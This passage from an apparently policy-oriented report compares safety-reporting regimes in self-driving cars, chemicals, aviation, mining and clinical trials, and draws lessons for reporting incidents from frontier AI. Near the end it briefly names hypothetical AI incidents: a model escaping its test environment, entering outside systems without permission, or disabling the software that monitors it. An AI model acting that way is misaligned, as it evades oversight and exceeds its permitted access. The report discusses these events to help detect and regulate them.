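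The order did not guarantee honest reports either. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had meant to show officials a video of the crash without explaining it, but a poor internet connection sometimes interrupted the video, and staff did not mention the dragging aloud.

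Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA, a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report, and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator. These sums were small compared with the billions General Motors had spent on the business. California's motor vehicle department hurt Cruise far more by suspending its driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise halted operations nationwide, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024. California has no comparable permit to take away from an AI developer.

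NHTSA has changed the order several times. In 2023 it gave companies five days to report less serious crashes and revised its definition of when a system is "engaged" (Walters and Watkins, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, 2023). In 2025 it replaced the one-day deadline with a five-day one (Mondaq, *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework*). One of Donald Trump's transition teams had reportedly wanted to scrap the programme. Consumer Reports welcomed its survival but complained that the changes ended some reporting and did little about companies that underreport crashes (*Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, 2025). The order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA was still taking comments on it that June (PolicyRisk, *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*). A government can weaken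 or drop a legal duty, much as a company can withdraw a voluntary promise, but the government has to do so in public.

### Chemicals

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main trade association responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on how much pollution a plant could release. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

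Since 1987, a separate federal law has required plants above a certain size to tell the Environmental Protection Agency how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, and the agency publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used these compulsory reports to test the voluntary programme. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

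Firms that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to join Responsible Care, and after joining they improved more slowly than firms outside it. This difference was no longer statistically significant in a stricter test of whether firms changed when they entered or left the programme. So the study is better evidence that the programme did not help than that it did harm. King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen" that made careless firms look careful.

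Members might also have measured their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study could not show whether the programme prevented accidents, which are too rare to measure well. The programme might even have helped non-members more than members by drawing attention to firms that had not joined.

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but it is hard to say how much the inventory contributed, because every large plant had to report and there was no similar exempt group for comparison. Lenox credited public pressure and more efficient production, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). By then the industry had replaced its old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King later concluded that successful schemes tend to have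 outsiders check compliance and to rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Another researcher credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. It had far fewer members, which competed less with one another, and it had the backing of a government regulator. It twice passed its findings to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. AI safety frameworks look more like Responsible Care, because developers largely set and judge their own targets.

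### Aviation

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a crew from another airline, United, had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed. Soon afterwards the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to collect and share reports of such near misses.

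Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA handed the reporting system to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. When a pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA a report, staff remove the names and return a slip that proves when the person reported. If the FAA later learns of the mistake another way, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence. This protection applies only if the person reported within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA had not found the same person in violation during the previous five years. It does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence.

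Aviation accidents fall under a separate, mandatory system. Aircraft operators must notify the NTSB immediately if someone dies or is seriously hurt, if the aircraft is substantially damaged, or if certain dangerous failures occur, even when nobody is hurt. The NTSB investigates but has no power to regulate airlines. The authorities therefore do not rely on voluntary reports to learn about the worst events, and the promise of leniency applies mainly to mistakes they might otherwise never learn about.

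*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reports that the NASA system has received more than two million reports since 1975 and produced safety information unavailable elsewhere. This is strong evidence that people are more candid when they don't have to fear punishment. It doesn't show how many accidents the system prevented, because there is no good comparison with a similar country or period that lacked it. The number of reports also doesn't measure how often mistakes happen, since people choose whether to send one.

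Railways copied aviation's reporting system with much less success. NASA ran both, but railway workers could take part only if their company joined, whereas pilots can report without their airline's consent. Just 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought the system ineffective. An AI reporting scheme that depends on each company's consent may therefore also struggle to attract and keep members, even if it promises the same confidentiality as NASA.

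The pilot also has something to gain, because reporting can save the pilot's licence. AI engineers have no licence to protect, and their employers might discourage them from reporting to outsiders. The FAA runs another voluntary programme with the help of labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. The closest equivalent for AI developers would probably be a confidential channel to an agency with no power to punish, with legal protection for any employee who used it.

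### Mining

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires American mine owners that file reports with the SEC to include their safety records in those reports. Crowell & Moring's *Mine Safety Disclosures to the SEC* (2014) describes this as one of the law's few non-financial requirements. Companies must list violations and other safety statistics. They must also file an 8-K soon after receiving certain orders, including one that a federal inspector issues when miners are in imminent danger.

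The information was already public on a government website, so the rule only put it in front of new readers. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines whose owners had to follow the rule with mines whose owners did not. After the rule, the covered mines had fewer safety citations and injuries than the others, and their labour productivity fell. Share prices and mutual fund holdings suggested that investors had become more aware of safety.

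The working paper covered 151 owners. Citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% relative to other mines, and injuries by 13%, according to Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an early version of the paper, found that disclosing an imminent danger order reduced a company's value by 0.39% on average, or $3.9 million for a company worth $1 billion. This is better evidence that investors react to safety news than anything yet available for AI. But such an order also sends miners out of the danger area and can interrupt production, so investors may have been reacting partly to lost output.

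The two groups of mines may have differed in other ways. The law passed three months after an explosion at a mine belonging to Massey Energy, a listed company, killed 29 people. Listed owners might have become more careful after that even without the law. The study also can't show the effect of legally requiring companies to reveal facts that nobody outside knew, which is the usual aim of AI disclosure laws.

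Listing a mine's owner on a stock exchange does not seem to improve safety by itself. *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, by Gilje and Wittry, found that safety in American coal mines got much worse under listed ownership, mainly in the mines whose productivity rose most. The two studies are compatible because one is about who owns a mine and the other is about what its owner has to report. Together they suggest that requiring listed AI developers to include a standard count of incidents in their annual reports could have a safety benefit that listing alone does not. The requirement would not cover private developers, just as the Dodd-Frank rule did not cover private mine owners.

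### Clinical trials

Drug companies used to decide whether to publish their trial results. A 2007 law required many sponsors (the companies, universities and agencies responsible for trials) to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a government website, within a year of collecting the main data. The law covers most trials that test whether a drug or device works, but not the earliest safety trials.

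*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) compared trials before and after the law, but only those behind psychiatric and neurological drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. Before the law, sponsors published all 72 trials with positive results, none misleadingly. Of the 29 trials without positive results, 10 remained unpublished and 7 were published with a misleading interpretation. After the law, sponsors published all six trials without positive results, one of them misleadingly. The share of trials with results on the website rose from 10% to 100%.

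Six trials are too few to prove much, and sponsors seeking approval for a drug have unusually strong reasons to obey the FDA. Medical journals had also begun to require researchers to register their trials. Still, doctors had earlier seen every successful trial but accurate reports of fewer than half of the disappointing ones, as one would expect when sellers choose what to disclose.

The law worked much less well across all the trials it covered. The rules were unclear until a new regulation took effect in 2017, and the first results under it were due in January 2018. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined all 4,209 trials it could identify as due to report results by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 of them (40.9%), and either on time or late for 63.8%. The proportion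 reported on time had stopped rising more than a year earlier.

The FDA could fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day it was late in reporting trial results, so a sponsor one year late could owe at least $3.65 million. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the government could have collected over $4 billion, but they found no record that it had fined anyone. This suggests that raising the $1 million maximum fine in California's AI law would make little difference unless companies expected the state to fine them.

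Companies did better than other sponsors, and the US government did worst, with only 31.4% of its trials reported on time. Sponsors with many registered trials also reported far more reliably than those with few, which suggests that much of the problem was poor administration rather than a wish to hide bad results. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) lists missed deadlines, staff turnover and sponsors that no longer exist as causes. FDA commissioner Marty Makary thinks companies are suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". Both explanations are probably true of some sponsors, but a lack of administrators would be a weak excuse for a frontier AI developer with thousands of staff.

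Even a letter can greatly increase reporting. By April 2021 the FDA had sent 57 preliminary notices about missing clinical trial results, while thousands of other sponsors had received none. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021) found in *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* that more than 90% of the recipients then reported, typically in about three weeks. There was no control group, and some might have reported anyway, but the speed suggests that the letters worked.

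The FDA has since become more active. By April 2026 it had sent 232 preliminary notices and 8 formal ones, according to Wicks and Clissold. In March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, and said that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered still had no results on the website (FDA, 2026). That is somewhat better than the 36% in 2019, though the two analyses may have counted different trials. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported that the agency sent formal notices to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October. RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* reported in 2026 that the agency had levied no fines in the previous five years.

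Europe's record is similar. Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* found that, of 234 trials with results due under a law in force since 2022, sponsors had reported 116 on time and 20 late. They had reported no substantive results for the other 98. Some sponsors had uploaded summaries without the number of participants or any outcome data, according to Clinical Leader's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026). Citeline's *CTIS results in the spotlight* reports that after health groups complained in June 2026, the European Medicines Agency began emailing sponsors when their results fell due.

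Outsiders can calculate these failure rates only because sponsors must register a trial near its start, before they know how it will turn out. Anyone can then see which registered trials have no reported results. AI developers have no such register. Requiring them to register important safety tests before running them would make failed tests harder to hide, although a developer could still explore a model's abilities informally first and register only the tests it expected the model to pass.

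### When reporting worked

The table compares the seven reporting systems on four conditions that seem to matter.

| System | Protects the reporter | Common format | Audience able to act | Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving safety assessments | No | Suggested topics only | Weak | None | Companies chose what to reveal |
| Self-driving crash reports | No | Yes | Regulator | Fines | Hundreds of crashes reported, others probably missed |
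| Responsible Care | No | No | Weak | Almost none | No measurable benefit to emissions |
| Toxics Release Inventory | No | Yes | Public, press, researchers | Fines | Emissions fell, for uncertain reasons |
| Aviation near-miss reports | Yes | Yes | NASA, FAA, airlines | None | More than two million reports |
| Mine safety records in SEC filings | No | Yes | Investors | SEC | Fewer citations and injuries |
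| Clinical trial results | No | Yes | Doctors, researchers | Rare | Most results late |

Protection matters most when an individual reports a mistake that nobody else has noticed. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for a lawsuit. The same protection would be dangerous for serious harm, because a company could escape responsibility by reporting it. Wei and Heim note that few systems succeed at both learning from mistakes and punishing them, and suggest a separate system for each, as in aviation.

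A common format lets outsiders compare companies, which is how King and Lenox could expose the weakness of Responsible Care. The law also has to define clearly what companies must report. Some American states used to exempt stolen data from their breach-reporting laws if it was encrypted. Companies in those states failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. California's definition of a critical safety incident leaves room for similar evasion.

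Mining is the clearest evidence that the audience matters, because the readers changed while the facts stayed the same. The new readers were investors, who had money at stake and could sell their shares. By contrast, California's emergency services office, which receives AI incident reports, has no power under SB 53 to stop a developer from using the model involved.

Enforcement mattered most where reporting embarrassed the company or took work. Trial sponsors that received letters mostly complied within weeks, while many that received none ignored the law for years. Someone also has to check that the reports are true and complete. Factory auditors in Gujarat reported false readings, and Cruise filed its reports on time but left out the most important fact.

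### How frontier AI differs

Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, which makes enforcement easier. The FDA has to track thousands of trial sponsors, but an AI regulator could read every frontier developer's reports and call any company that was late. However, the small number makes confidentiality harder. NASA can hide a pilot among hundreds of thousands of others, but if a report described a new model escaping its test environment, readers could narrow the source to a few companies even if none was named. The small number also limits research, since nobody can study ten developers the way King and Lenox compared thousands of plants.

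The nuclear industry also had few companies, and its self-regulation seems to have worked. But power companies competed much less than AI developers do, and each knew that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers share that risk to some extent, but one that reveals a weakness may quickly lose customers to a rival. Wei and Heim think this competition could discourage voluntary reporting.

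AI also changes faster than most of these industries. The 2007 clinical trials law took ten years to become a clear set of rules, and several generations of AI models could be released and replaced in a fraction of that time. NHTSA's order is a better precedent in this respect because the agency could revise it without waiting for Congress, though this also let the agency relax the deadlines in 2025. Fast change also makes it hard to tell whether reporting helps. A pound of arsenic was as poisonous in 1996 as in 1987, so releases in those years can be compared, but a test that challenged one year's AI models may be trivial for the next year's.

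The hardest problem is deciding what to count. Chemical plants reported pounds of pollution, carmakers reported crashes, and mine owners reported injuries and citations. There is no similar unit for the risk that an AI model will help cause a catastrophe. Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, even an AI "incident" had no agreed definition. A general-purpose model can also do harm in almost any industry, so the evidence may be scattered among hospitals, banks and police forces that don't know an AI model was involved.

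Regulators could start with events that are easier to recognize, such as a model entering an outside computer system without permission or disabling the software that monitors it. Most would be near misses, which are far more common than accidents (up to 300 times as common, by one healthcare estimate that Wei and Heim cite). The rules would also have to specify which records to search and let someone outside the company repeat the search.
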